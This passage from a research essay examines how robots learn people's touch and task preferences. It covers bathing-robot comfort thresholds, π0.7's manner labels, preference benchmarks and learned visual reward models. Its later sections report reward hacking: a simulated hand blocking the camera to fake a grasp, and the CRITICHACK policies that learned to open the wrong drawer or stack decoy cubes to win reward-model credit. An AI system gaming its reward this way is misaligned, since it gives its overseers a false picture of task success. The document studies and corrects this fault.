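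Madan and colleagues chose descriptions over numbers after a small experiment. Eleven people aged 21 to 28, none with mobility limitations, sat in a wheelchair with the robot's forearm against their right arm, or lay on a bed with the robot's arm against their lower abdomen. They gave feedback either as a description in words or as a change in newtons, while a hidden person did part of the machine's work (a "Wizard of Oz" study). Ten of the 11 preferred descriptions, which they rated as significantly less mentally demanding, less hurried and less irritating.

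This is good evidence that people dislike estimating newtons. But the ratings measured the effort of giving feedback, so they do not show which method led to a more comfortable force. A joystick or slider, as used in the finger-pressing experiments, would also spare people from estimating newtons, but the study did not test one.

The robot's code can also express much less than ordinary speech, with no way to represent a complaint that the cloth is cold, that the touch tickles or that the robot is taking too long over one spot. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system for people with paralysis that uses a language model to interpret longer comments, together with details of the user's condition, but it too converts them into preset options, such as low, medium or high speed. A better interpreter would reduce misunderstandings, but it could not preserve a distinction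 that the robot has no setting for.

### Rehearsing away from the person

Trying a new order on the person could hurt her, because moving one body part up the list can suddenly increase the force on another. After a complaint, the robot therefore goes through five steps:

1. It records the positions and forces and updates the threshold.
2. It moves its arm to a safe position.
3. It recreates the scene in a simulation.
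4. It tries out orders there until the algorithm settles on one.
5. It returns to the person and continues with the new order.

These pauses averaged 52 seconds and fell to about 30 as the robot's estimates improved. Pausing is much safer than experimenting on the person's body, but someone lying half-washed may keep quiet about further discomfort to avoid another pause, and the robot will then treat her silence as satisfaction.

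The simulation does not need to match the person's shape exactly. When the researchers made the shapes in the model fit less closely, the robot needed only about 12 per cent more feedback. The thresholds are a more serious source of error. A simulated person complains when a force exceeds one of her stored thresholds, so rehearsal can find an order that stays within the thresholds, but only the real person can reveal that a threshold is wrong.

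### What the bathing trial measured

Eight people took part in a bed-bathing trial in which the robot wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. None had visible mobility limitations, but they practised acting as if they did and kept still while the robot touched them. Each person tried both LinUCB-Rank and the rule that reorders body parts by excess force. Seven said they would prefer LinUCB-Rank for caregiving. The table gives their average ratings out of 5.

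| | Reordering rule | LinUCB-Rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 | 0.53 |
| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 | 0.06 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 | 0.17 |

The ratings suggest that people preferred LinUCB-Rank because it cleaned better, though Madan and colleagues present the preference as support for adapting to how people want to be touched. The largest difference was in task performance, and one participant remarked that both methods got stuck at first but LinUCB-Rank did well on its second attempt. Comfort was already close to the maximum with the simpler rule, which left little room to show an improvement in comfort. The trial was a reasonable test of whether the system works around a living person, but it gives only weak evidence about whether the system finds the touch that person wants.

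### A comfort threshold that nobody felt

The robot needs a threshold for every body part before anyone has complained. Madan and colleagues calculate it as

comfort threshold = 0.7 × pain limit × sensitivity ratio

The pain limit comes from Behrens and colleagues. The sensitivity ratio comes from a survey of 98 people aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. They looked at a sketch of a soft, inflated household robot and marked which of 37 body regions they would let it touch for practical help, in emergencies and to show sympathy. People most often chose the arms and hands, and favoured the back for help that involved more support. Very few chose the buttocks or genitals. A region's ratio is the number of times people chose it divided by the number for the most popular region.

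The next table combines Behrens and colleagues' limits for slow, blunt pressure with made-up ratios.

| Body part | Pain limit | Ratio (made up) | Comfort threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm | 100 N | 1.00 | 70 N |
| Shoulder | 60 N | 0.50 | 21 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 0.25 | 10.5 N |

In this example, the shoulder and the abdomen have the same pain limit, but the robot may press twice as hard on the shoulder because twice as many people accept a touch there. Whether someone accepts a touch and how firm she wants it to be are different questions. She might not want a robot near her stomach at all, yet prefer a firm touch if it has to wash there, because light touches tickle. The formula gives the least accepted regions a threshold close to zero. A nurse would recognise the low acceptance as a wish for privacy, but a controller would treat almost any contact there as too forceful, even though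 a full wash has to include those regions.

The 70-newton threshold for the forearm has a different problem. Madan and colleagues call the factor of 0.7 conservative, but 75 per cent of people are already in pain at the limit it reduces. On Behrens and colleagues' curve, 70 newtons would hurt about 44 per cent of the group, and keeping that share to 5 per cent would require a threshold of about 35 newtons. The robot's arm may spread its force over a larger area than the foam disc did, so fewer people might feel pain in practice, but a force that hurts anywhere near 40 per cent of people is not a comfort threshold in the ordinary sense.

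The calculated thresholds are only a starting point. Madan and colleagues say that what people state in advance can differ from their comfort under real contact, which also depends on speed, duration, clothing and fatigue, so their robot takes feedback. But the starting point affects how much a person has to put up with first. Suppose each "a bit" lowers the threshold by 20 per cent. Lowering it from 70 newtons to under four would take 13 complaints and more than six minutes of pauses, at 30 seconds each. The robot might press far more lightly than its threshold allows, and then the person would never need to complain, but that would be because of the recorded path, not the threshold.

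The survey and the bathing trial also did not test the robot's touch on people who need help bathing. Many of the people surveyed might one day need such a robot, but they only imagined its touch, and the people who felt it in the trial did not need the help. Researchers could close much of this gap by letting people with limited mobility adjust the force on several parts of their own bodies, then comparing the chosen forces with the formula.

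### Discomfort below the pain limit

Experiments with dressing robots give some idea of how far below the pain threshold discomfort begins. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a robot pulled a sleeve up a person's arm while the researchers deliberately made the cloth snag. In three trials without force control, the force rose to between 40 and 60 newtons, and the person ended each trial with the emergency stop. The paper calls these forces uncomfortable, though they are well below the 70 newtons in the forearm example. Only two healthy people from the research group took part, and a tight sleeve presses differently from a robot's arm, so the results are a reason for caution but don't establish a comfort limit for bathing.

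Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*. Their robot dressed 12 people in long-sleeved garments while they moved their arms, for example to wave or scratch their heads. It stopped if the force exceeded 18 newtons, about a quarter of the lowest pain limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for any part of the arm. After each trial, participants rated the force and their comfort separately on seven-point scales.

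Participants' ratings of comfort and of whether the force was appropriate differed significantly between three versions of the robot. They generally agreed that the version trained with both vision and force applied an appropriate force and was comfortable, but were neutral or only somewhat positive about the other two. The vision-and-force version also pulled the sleeve further up the arm, which may have improved all its ratings. A pain limit could not have predicted the differences, because all three versions stayed far below it.

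The training reward in this study included a penalty that rose with the square of the force up to eight newtons, a level at or above 95 per cent of the forces in the training data. Beyond eight newtons the penalty stayed constant, so the robot received the same penalty for pulling at 17 newtons as at eight. Increasing the force from one newton to four lowered the reward by about 0.02 points on a scale from −1 to 1, and a small improvement in progress up the arm could easily outweigh that.

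### When the robot answers a different complaint

Rafiq and colleagues also let people complain through a chatbot. If someone typed "too tight", the chatbot offered to continue more gently or to stop. But the software treated "be more gentle" the same as "slow down", so the robot moved more slowly. In the trial the researchers describe in detail, the robot slowed step by step while the force remained stable, then stopped without finishing when it reached its lowest speed. Two of the three trials with reports of pain ended this way. In the third, the person confirmed that the slower speed was comfortable and the robot finished.

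Slowing down is a sensible response to some complaints because it gives a person time to move her arm or stop the robot, but it does not loosen a tight sleeve. By the system's own measure, the robot still became gentler every time it slowed down. The vocabulary had a specification gap because the person complained about force and the only setting connected to her complaint was speed. The researchers staged the reports of pain, so the trials show how the system responds to such words, not whether real pain would have eased.

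Even when the robot understands the words, a stated preference may not be about comfort. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) reports a test of a deformable spoon for feeding robots in which 16 people rated ordinary utensils as significantly more comfortable. Yet ten of them said they would prefer the new spoon, and two considered the options equal. Presumably they weighed comfort against other things they cared about. A robot that learned only by asking which spoon people preferred would have chosen the less comfortable one for most of them, and most would have been content with it.

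People can also judge a robot's use of force differently without reporting a clear difference in comfort. *Soft and Compliant Contact-Rich Hair Manipulation and Care* (2025) compares a hair-care robot that uses force feedback with one that relies on vision. When the robots finger-combed people's hair, participants rated the use of force as significantly more appropriate with force feedback, but their comfort ratings did not differ significantly. A bathing robot could therefore get three different answers if it asked a person whether it was pressing too hard, whether she was comfortable, and whether she wanted it to wash her again tomorrow.

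## Telling a general-purpose robot model how to do a task

The bathing robot could respond to a complaint only by raising or lowering a threshold, by a little or a lot. A VLA accepts any sentence, such as "wipe her forearm carefully", but "carefully" changes the movement only as far as the training data connected that word with movement.

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, is a good case to examine because its training data describe how a robot did each task as well as what it did. It may no longer be the company's newest model. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), outside developers have been able to fine-tune its "latest models" since October.

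### Labels for how a task was done

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, wanted to train on poor recordings as well as good ones, including failures and the practice attempts of older models such as π\*0.6. A model that imitates all of these equally learns a mediocre average. The researchers therefore labelled the recordings and included the labels in the model's prompt during training:

- **Speed:** the length of the whole recording, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. On most of the robots, 500 steps take ten seconds.
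- **Quality:** a score from 1 to 5, given by human annotators.
- **Mistake:** whether the robot made a mistake in that part of the recording, such as failing to grasp an object. Humans supplied these labels too.
- **Control mode:** whether the model's commands set the robot's joints or the position of its hand.

The prompt also includes the task, the current step and sometimes pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. In one example, the task is to peel vegetables and the current step is to pick up the peeler. The labels specify a speed of 8,000 steps (two minutes and 40 seconds), a quality of 5, no mistakes and joint control.

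To ask for a manner of execution, a user fills in the labels, and the model produces the kind of movement that went with them in training. The "Advantage: positive" label in RECAP works in the same way. The software can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. Like Diffusion Policy, the model refines random noise into a movement, and each refinement becomes

refinement with labels + β × (refinement with labels − refinement without labels)

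where β is between 1.3 and 2.2.

In their experiments, Ai and colleagues always asked for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a higher speed than in about 85 per cent of the recordings of that task. The results show whether labels help a model perform at its best, but not whether a user can use them to choose between two equally good ways of doing something.

### What the experiments measured

A single π0.7 model made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes about as well as the π\*0.6 models trained separately for each task. It also completed more boxes and more of the hardest laundry items per hour. A version trained without the speed, quality and mistake labels did worse on every task, mainly because it was slower.

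The researchers also trained eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings or all of them, each with and without labels. The model kept improving as they added lower-quality recordings with labels, but could get worse when they added them without labels.

π0.7 was also better than its predecessors at following instructions about what to do. It could even put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish when told to, although its training data showed the opposite. Success rates were often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks and between 60 and 80 per cent on unfamiliar ones. On a type of robot that had never folded laundry, it folded shirts successfully in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who were also new to folding shirts with that robot, succeeded in 80.6 per cent.

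Verbal coaching helped with longer tasks. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only that instruction, it made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give such instructions. On five tasks, the second model's instructions roughly matched live coaching, and nobody had to steer the robot through a new demonstration.

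The wording of an instruction can also matter a great deal. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher says that the robot in an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5 per cent of the time at first, and 95 per cent after she spent about half an hour improving the explanation. These figures come from an interview and do not appear in the paper.

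Coaches told the robot which step to do next, and none of the experiments tested force or comfort. Like π\*0.6, the model receives no force readings, and the scoring rules mostly reward results. The robot earns one point for pushing a French press plunger to the bottom, whether it eases the plunger down or rams it. In peeling, it earns points for the share of peel removed. The criteria closest to gentleness are that a box should have no "major damage" and that a robot driving through a door should not bump the frame.

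### What the word "carefully" can change

A word can change the robot's movement only if the recordings labelled with that word, or with similar words, differ from the others. Suppose a company has 100 recordings of wiping, half of them slow and half fast. An annotator watching the videos cannot see how hard each wipe presses, so she goes by speed and labels the 50 slow ones "carefully". If half the wipes in each group were light and half were firm, a robot told to wipe carefully will wipe slowly but still press firmly half the time. Multiplying the label's effect by β won't help, because the labelled and unlabelled recordings have no difference in pressure to multiply.

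If 35 of the slow wipes happened to be light, "carefully" would produce a light wipe 70 per cent of the time. The word would then affect pressure, but only because pressure and speed were correlated in the data.

A VLA has also learned from a great deal of ordinary text, so it may respond sensibly to words that no annotator used. For example, it might treat "tenderly" much like "carefully". But text about a tender touch contains no joint positions, so the model can connect the new word only to differences in movement that it learned from robot data.

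None of π0.7's labels is a good substitute for care. The speed label covers the whole recording, so asking for ten more seconds doesn't specify whether the robot should slow down over the bone or on the way to the arm. Ai and colleagues note that faster recordings often contain fewer mistakes. The slow ones are therefore likely to include many dropped objects and second attempts, and asking for a slow wipe could produce hesitation instead of care. The quality and mistake labels should reduce this problem, but an annotator who gives every clean, smooth wipe a 5 scores a wipe at one newton of force the same as a wipe at four.

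A force label would be a more direct solution. A robot with a force sensor could automatically label its recordings with the force it used, as π0.7's training software labels recordings with their length. A user could then ask for two newtons just as they could ask for 8,000 steps. The woman would still have to find the force that suits her, perhaps by trying several, as the exoskeleton wearers did with a touch screen.

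Another option is to show the robot what to do. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, argues that language usually leaves a physical task underspecified. Someone can say "put away the groceries" but not exactly how they like the jars arranged, and Paxton thinks that one demonstration on the same hardware would be far more precise. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist that accepts such demonstrations. A person performs a task once with a pair of simple grippers, for 3 to 12 seconds, and the model then attempts it from new starting positions without retraining.

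A model may copy the goal of a demonstration without copying its manner. Researchers taught GEN-1.5 to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then gave it a dustpan instead. It pushed the blocks onto the dustpan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Changing the movement was the right response to a new tool, but somebody who demonstrates a light stroke wants the robot to keep the movement. The model also couldn't learn how hard to press unless the grippers recorded pressure.

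### Which stated preferences a model follows

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested whether VLAs follow personal preferences that users put into words. Their benchmark has 312 simulated tasks, each of which combines a job, such as putting a mug on a table, with a preference or with none. The 37 preferences are of three types:

- 8 *motion* preferences, such as "slow down", "avoid sudden acceleration" or keeping away from the stove
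- 14 *skill* preferences, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing an object instead of lifting it
- 15 *user-profile* preferences, such as liking red objects, dairy products or double portions

The benchmark measures whether the robot completes the job separately from how well it satisfies the preference. Each successful attempt gets a satisfaction score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and each failed attempt gets 0. The table gives average scores for π0.5, which was the best of six models before any training on preferences. It shows π0.5's scores before that training, its scores after training on demonstrations that followed the preferences, and the trained model's satisfaction scores with the objects in a new layout.

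| Preference type | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after | Satisfaction in new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 100.0% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

Before training, π0.5 nearly always completed the task when the preference concerned motion or skill, but it largely ignored the preference. Its satisfaction scores of about 25 per cent may even overstate how well it followed these preferences. The motion and skill scores are each a quarter of the success rate, as they would be if every successful attempt had scored ¼, the lowest score above zero. User-profile preferences lowered the success rate itself, because they change which object the robot has to pick up.

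Training helped a great deal, but much of the improvement disappeared when the objects were in a different place. A robot that had learned to pick up a mug by its handle on one table could fail to do so on another. The success rate for skill preferences also fell after training, perhaps because the robot was now trying the requested method, which may be harder than its usual one.

Hints were harder to follow than direct requests. For example, "The mug just came out of the microwave" implies that the robot should use the handle. The model trained only on stated preferences scored 42.6 per cent for satisfaction on such hints. Adding ordinary recordings without preferences to the training data raised this to 70.1 per cent, but lowered the score for motion preferences from 85.4 to 66.1 per cent.

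Words such as "carefully" can refer to several qualities at once, and a model that has learned qualities in combination may not be able to produce each one separately. Li and colleagues trained the model on a pair of preferences together and on one of the pair alone, then asked it for the other alone. The model completed the job in 37.5 per cent of attempts, but its satisfaction score was zero. If the same happened with wiping, a robot that had learned "slow and light" and "slow" could not produce a wipe that was light but quick.

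The benchmark favors verbal instructions because it includes only preferences that people can express in language and software can measure. It excludes subjective judgements, and none of its 37 preferences concerns force. The study did not include π0.7, which might score higher than π0.5 because it follows instructions better.

### How much of a judgement fits into words

Even a model that followed every stated preference would miss whatever people cannot state. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much that is for written texts. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including software, mathematics, fiction and humour. The judgements were real decisions, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a story. The researchers turned them into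 42 prediction tasks and divided each preference into four parts:

preference = verifiable part + articulable part + tacit part + noise and personal taste

They compared three models to measure the first three parts. The first receives only the results of computer programs, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The second also receives scores from a language model that judges the text against written criteria, such as whether the rhythm holds when read aloud. The *full model* receives the text and these scores, and learns directly from people's judgements. The *articulability gap* is how much better the full model predicts than the second model.

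The measure of prediction is the probability that a model ranks a text people preferred above one they did not, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on stories in a Reddit forum, the model with written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is therefore

(0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5) = 57 per cent

and the remaining 43 per cent is the gap. The share varies widely between kinds of judgement:

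| Judgement | Share captured by written criteria |
|---|---|
| Editors' best-of lists of stories | all of it |
| Votes on jokes | about 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Votes on stories | 57% |

Gaps also appeared in tasks where correctness might seem to be all that matters, reaching 26 per cent for some mathematics tasks and 28 per cent for some software tasks. They tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement. Spangher and colleagues connect this with what Collins calls collective knowledge, which changes too often for anyone to write down.

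A gap could also mean that the researchers had overlooked some criteria. To check, they estimated the value of undiscovered criteria from how often further searches found new ones. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that further criteria could raise it to at most 0.668. They also removed clues that predict votes without reflecting quality, such as the time of posting. These checks are good evidence that the gap is real, although the researchers do not claim to have proved that it consists of tacit knowledge.

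The missing part affects which text a model chooses. In 13 of 16 tasks where people had picked from a group of texts, the full model matched their choice more often than the criteria-based model did. When the two models disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often.

The researchers then tested what happens when a system selects for stated criteria. For each prompt, they collected 18 texts written by language models, along with some by people, and ranked them with both models. The full model's favourite came on average at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking. The criteria-based model's favourite averaged about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking, where a text picked at random would average the 50th. Spangher and colleagues conclude that stressing stated criteria loses unstated preference, and that the reverse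 happens to a lesser degree. The difference between 60 and 70 is modest, and nobody judged the generated texts. The researchers also did not train a language model to score well on either ranking, so the result only suggests what such training might do.

### From texts to touch

All of these judgements concern texts, so they bear on physical skill only by analogy. The gap could well be larger for touch, because an instruction about touch has to be turned into a force, whereas written criteria and written texts are both made of words. The method also counts a criterion as articulable if software can put it into words, even if the people who made the judgement could not. The gap between what people prefer and what they themselves can say is therefore probably larger than the figures suggest, for texts as well as touch.

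On the other hand, touch may be simpler to describe than a short story. If the woman wants two newtons of force on the muscle and one over the bone, those two numbers describe much of her preference, and a sensor can check both.

The analogy is weakest for personal taste. Spangher and colleagues study preferences that people share, so they group personal taste with noise. But a robot wiping one person's arm has to learn that person's taste.

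The interviews with surgeons come closer to a physical measurement, but their list of steps could not include anything no surgeon can describe. A better test would have people feel several hundred wipes of known force and speed and rate each one. One model would predict the ratings from stated criteria, such as whether the cloth eased off over the bone, and another would predict them from the full sensor recordings. The difference in their accuracy would show how much a verbal instruction leaves out. But nobody can feel 2.8 million wipes, so the researchers would have to combine ratings from many people without averaging away the differences between them.

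## Training a robot against a learned visual judge

A robot that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts, more than anyone would want to rate. Researchers therefore train a reward model to score the attempts, usually from video and a written instruction. The robot then learns to do whatever raises the score, which may differ from the instructed task.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

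OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an early example. A simulated robot had to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain how such judgements become a reward. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. Training adjusts the reward model until the total rewards it gives the clips, R₁ and R₂, predict the choices as well as possible:

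probability of choosing clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the model scores one clip a point higher than another, people should choose the higher-scoring clip 73 per cent of the time. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same, people choose each about half the time, and the model learns to reward them equally. The robot then gets no extra reward for a real grasp, which is harder than faking one by holding its hand in front of the camera.

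### What today's reward models receive

Newer reward models don't need fresh comparisons for every task. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million recordings, mostly from 21 types of robot. The model takes an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and video frames. For each frame, it estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. During training, the progress targets for a successful demonstration rise evenly from start to finish, as they do in the touch-based TaRL. Failed recordings have no such targets, so Robometer learns from them by comparison. It is trained to rank a success above a failure, for example, and a video played forwards above the same video partly rewound.

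In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), given the instruction and a video of the whole attempt. Most available recordings show successes, so they turned some into failures by cutting the video short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot.

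Training against either model can improve a real robot's performance. With RoboReward, success at opening a drawer rose from 10 to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when a person gave the rewards. In a different test, 45 minutes of training against Robometer raised success from 20 to 85 per cent. RoboReward reached only 55 per cent in that test, because it often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Each figure comes from just 20 trials.

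Neither model receives force readings. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models of this kind take the goal as a sentence, which can leave the physical details of progress unspecified. The usual training targets do not supply those details either. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains on the order of frames, so that later frames count as more progress. A firm wipe and a light one that take the same time would have identical targets.

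### The right drawer and the wrong one

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, studied what a policy learns when it trains against a learned visual reward model. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above is already partly open. If the robot fails the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the researchers count a *wrong-object failure*. They take the drawer positions from the simulator, which the reward model cannot access.

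The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, opened the right drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1 per cent. The researchers trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts per run, and tested every copy on the same 512 episodes. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
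|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, following its published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last reward, true completion, comes from the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer opened. It raised only the success rate, since the 1.6-point change in the other measure is well within the margin of error. With Robometer, both measures rose in all five training runs. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement with every reward.

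The published recipe ends an attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the probability passed 0.6 in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures and only 73 per cent of real successes. Liang and colleagues had criticised RoboReward for rewarding actions on the wrong object, but their own model, Robometer, has the same fault.

Luo and colleagues also ran policies from the simulation on a real robot arm in front of a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for each row of the next table.

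| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After training on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After training on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap between 24.2 and 10.0 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is clear but its size is uncertain. None of the policies had trained on the real robot, so the test shows that a habit learned in simulation can carry over to a physical machine.

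### Accuracy figures that hid the fault

A developer would normally test a reward model before using it. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer had a probability of 0.850 of scoring a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. But only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, and in most of the other 352 the robot made little progress. The overall figure is a weighted average of two comparisons:

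(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer easily distinguished successes from the other failures (0.914) but barely distinguished successes from wrong-object failures (0.539). Even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

The researchers rescored videos with different instructions to find out what Robometer was responding to. For "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. For "open the top drawer", videos of the robot successfully opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while videos of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. So Robometer responds to the kind of task but not reliably to which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward made the same mistake. Both models had been trained on mismatched videos and instructions, but Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs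 the right action on another object in the same scene.

### Why both outcomes became more common

Training usually limits how far a policy can stray from its initial behaviour. Suppose that an outcome has share *p* before training and share *q* afterwards, and earns reward *r*. With a penalty for straying, training looks for the new shares that maximise

sum of *q* × *r* − β × sum of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*)

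The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new shares are from the old ones, and β sets the price of that distance. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing. This requires *r* − β ln(*q*/*p*) to be the same for every outcome, which rearranges to

new share = old share × exp(reward/β) ÷ total

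The total is the sum of the numerators, so the new shares add up to 1.

The next table applies the formula to the drawer task, with β set to 0.5 for illustration. The first two rewards are Robometer's averages on the initial policy's attempts, and the third follows from its overall average of 0.32.

| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
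| Average reward | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| exp(reward/0.5) | 3.60 | 3.39 | 1.43 |
| Old share × exp(reward/0.5) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| New share | 30% | 23% | 47% |

Attempts that end at either drawer become more common, and attempts in which little happens become less common. The measured shares after training were 27 per cent for success and 25 per cent for the wrong drawer. We should not expect close agreement, because an average hides differences within each outcome and real training can also create new behaviour.

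When β is large, exp(reward/β) is roughly 1 + reward/β, so an outcome becomes more common if its reward is above the average of the attempts it competes with, and less common if it is below. A wrong-object failure gets a reward of 0.61, while the average is 0.32, so these failures become more common even though successes score slightly higher.

Optimising harder by lowering β does not solve the problem. At β = 0.05, the formula gives 69 per cent successes and 31 per cent wrong-object failures. The result is worse if the wrong drawer earns a higher reward than the right one, as it did with a second initial policy (0.70 compared with 0.63). In a restricted version of the experiment with this second policy, one training run raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and cut successes from 12 to 4.

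The formula also suggests that the fault matters less for a robot that is already competent. If 90 per cent of attempts succeeded and each kind of failure made up 5 per cent, the average reward would be about 0.62. The reward of 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer would then be slightly below average, and gentle training would barely change how often the robot did so. The initial policies in these experiments failed most of the time, so the results may overstate the risk for a robot that rarely fails.

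### A prediction made before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. In a second simulated task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacks the decoy instead of the correct cube, and the relevant comparison is between the rewards for those two outcomes. When the decoy was almost the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was.

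The researchers predicted that training would increase decoy stacks when the near-red decoy was in the second position. They predicted no increase when the cubes swapped places, or when the target stayed in the first position but training also included a blue decoy. Decoy stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the arrangement where they predicted an increase, and fell from 18 per cent to zero in the other two. Training on true success removed them in all three.

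This strongly supports the explanation, because no one could have singled out one arrangement just from knowing that Robometer is flawed. But applying the rule requires knowing which outcomes replace each other. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks earned about 0.52 and the average attempt 0.34, so anyone who compared decoy stacks with all attempts, as in the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted an increase.

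### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward without retraining Robometer. After each attempt, their software moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, then re-renders the video frames and passes them to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, and the instruction did not name that drawer, the new frames show a cabinet on which nothing has moved. The average reward for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

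Training on this reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69 per cent, it eliminated them and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real robot, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies.

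In one control, rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the fault, so the improvement came from the reset. In another, the researchers gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. That rule was too strict, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training with it cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

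The repair requires a simulator that can copy a scene and move objects in it, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names. It could fail when the robot has to clear an unnamed object out of the way, since the reset would put the obstacle back. It removes only the credit for moving the wrong object and leaves the reward model's other errors uncorrected.

### The same movement in different words

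Some reward models score the same robot video differently when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 robot recordings and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. In their opening example, a model gives the same video the opposite score when "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" is reworded to start with "After picking radish".

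The researchers paraphrased by replacing words with synonyms, rearranging sentences, or restating an action as a goal or a goal as an action. Three language models checked each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded it if any model found a difference in meaning, including an added word such as "slowly". The table shows how often the same recording received a failing score (1 or 2) with one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) with another.

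| Model | Synonyms | Rearranged sentence | Action restated as goal, or vice versa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

Training on scored robot recordings seems to make a model more consistent. The comparison probably favours RoboReward, though, because it uses recordings from the test set that Lee and colleagues built from the same sources as RoboReward's training data. The study did not include Robometer.

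If two carers ask for the same wipe in different words, their robots could learn to behave differently. A robot trained with a single wording at least receives a consistent reward, even if that reward is wrong. When Jeung and colleagues had models choose the best of several recordings, the more consistent models chose better, even among those with similar average errors.

### A light press and a hard one that look alike

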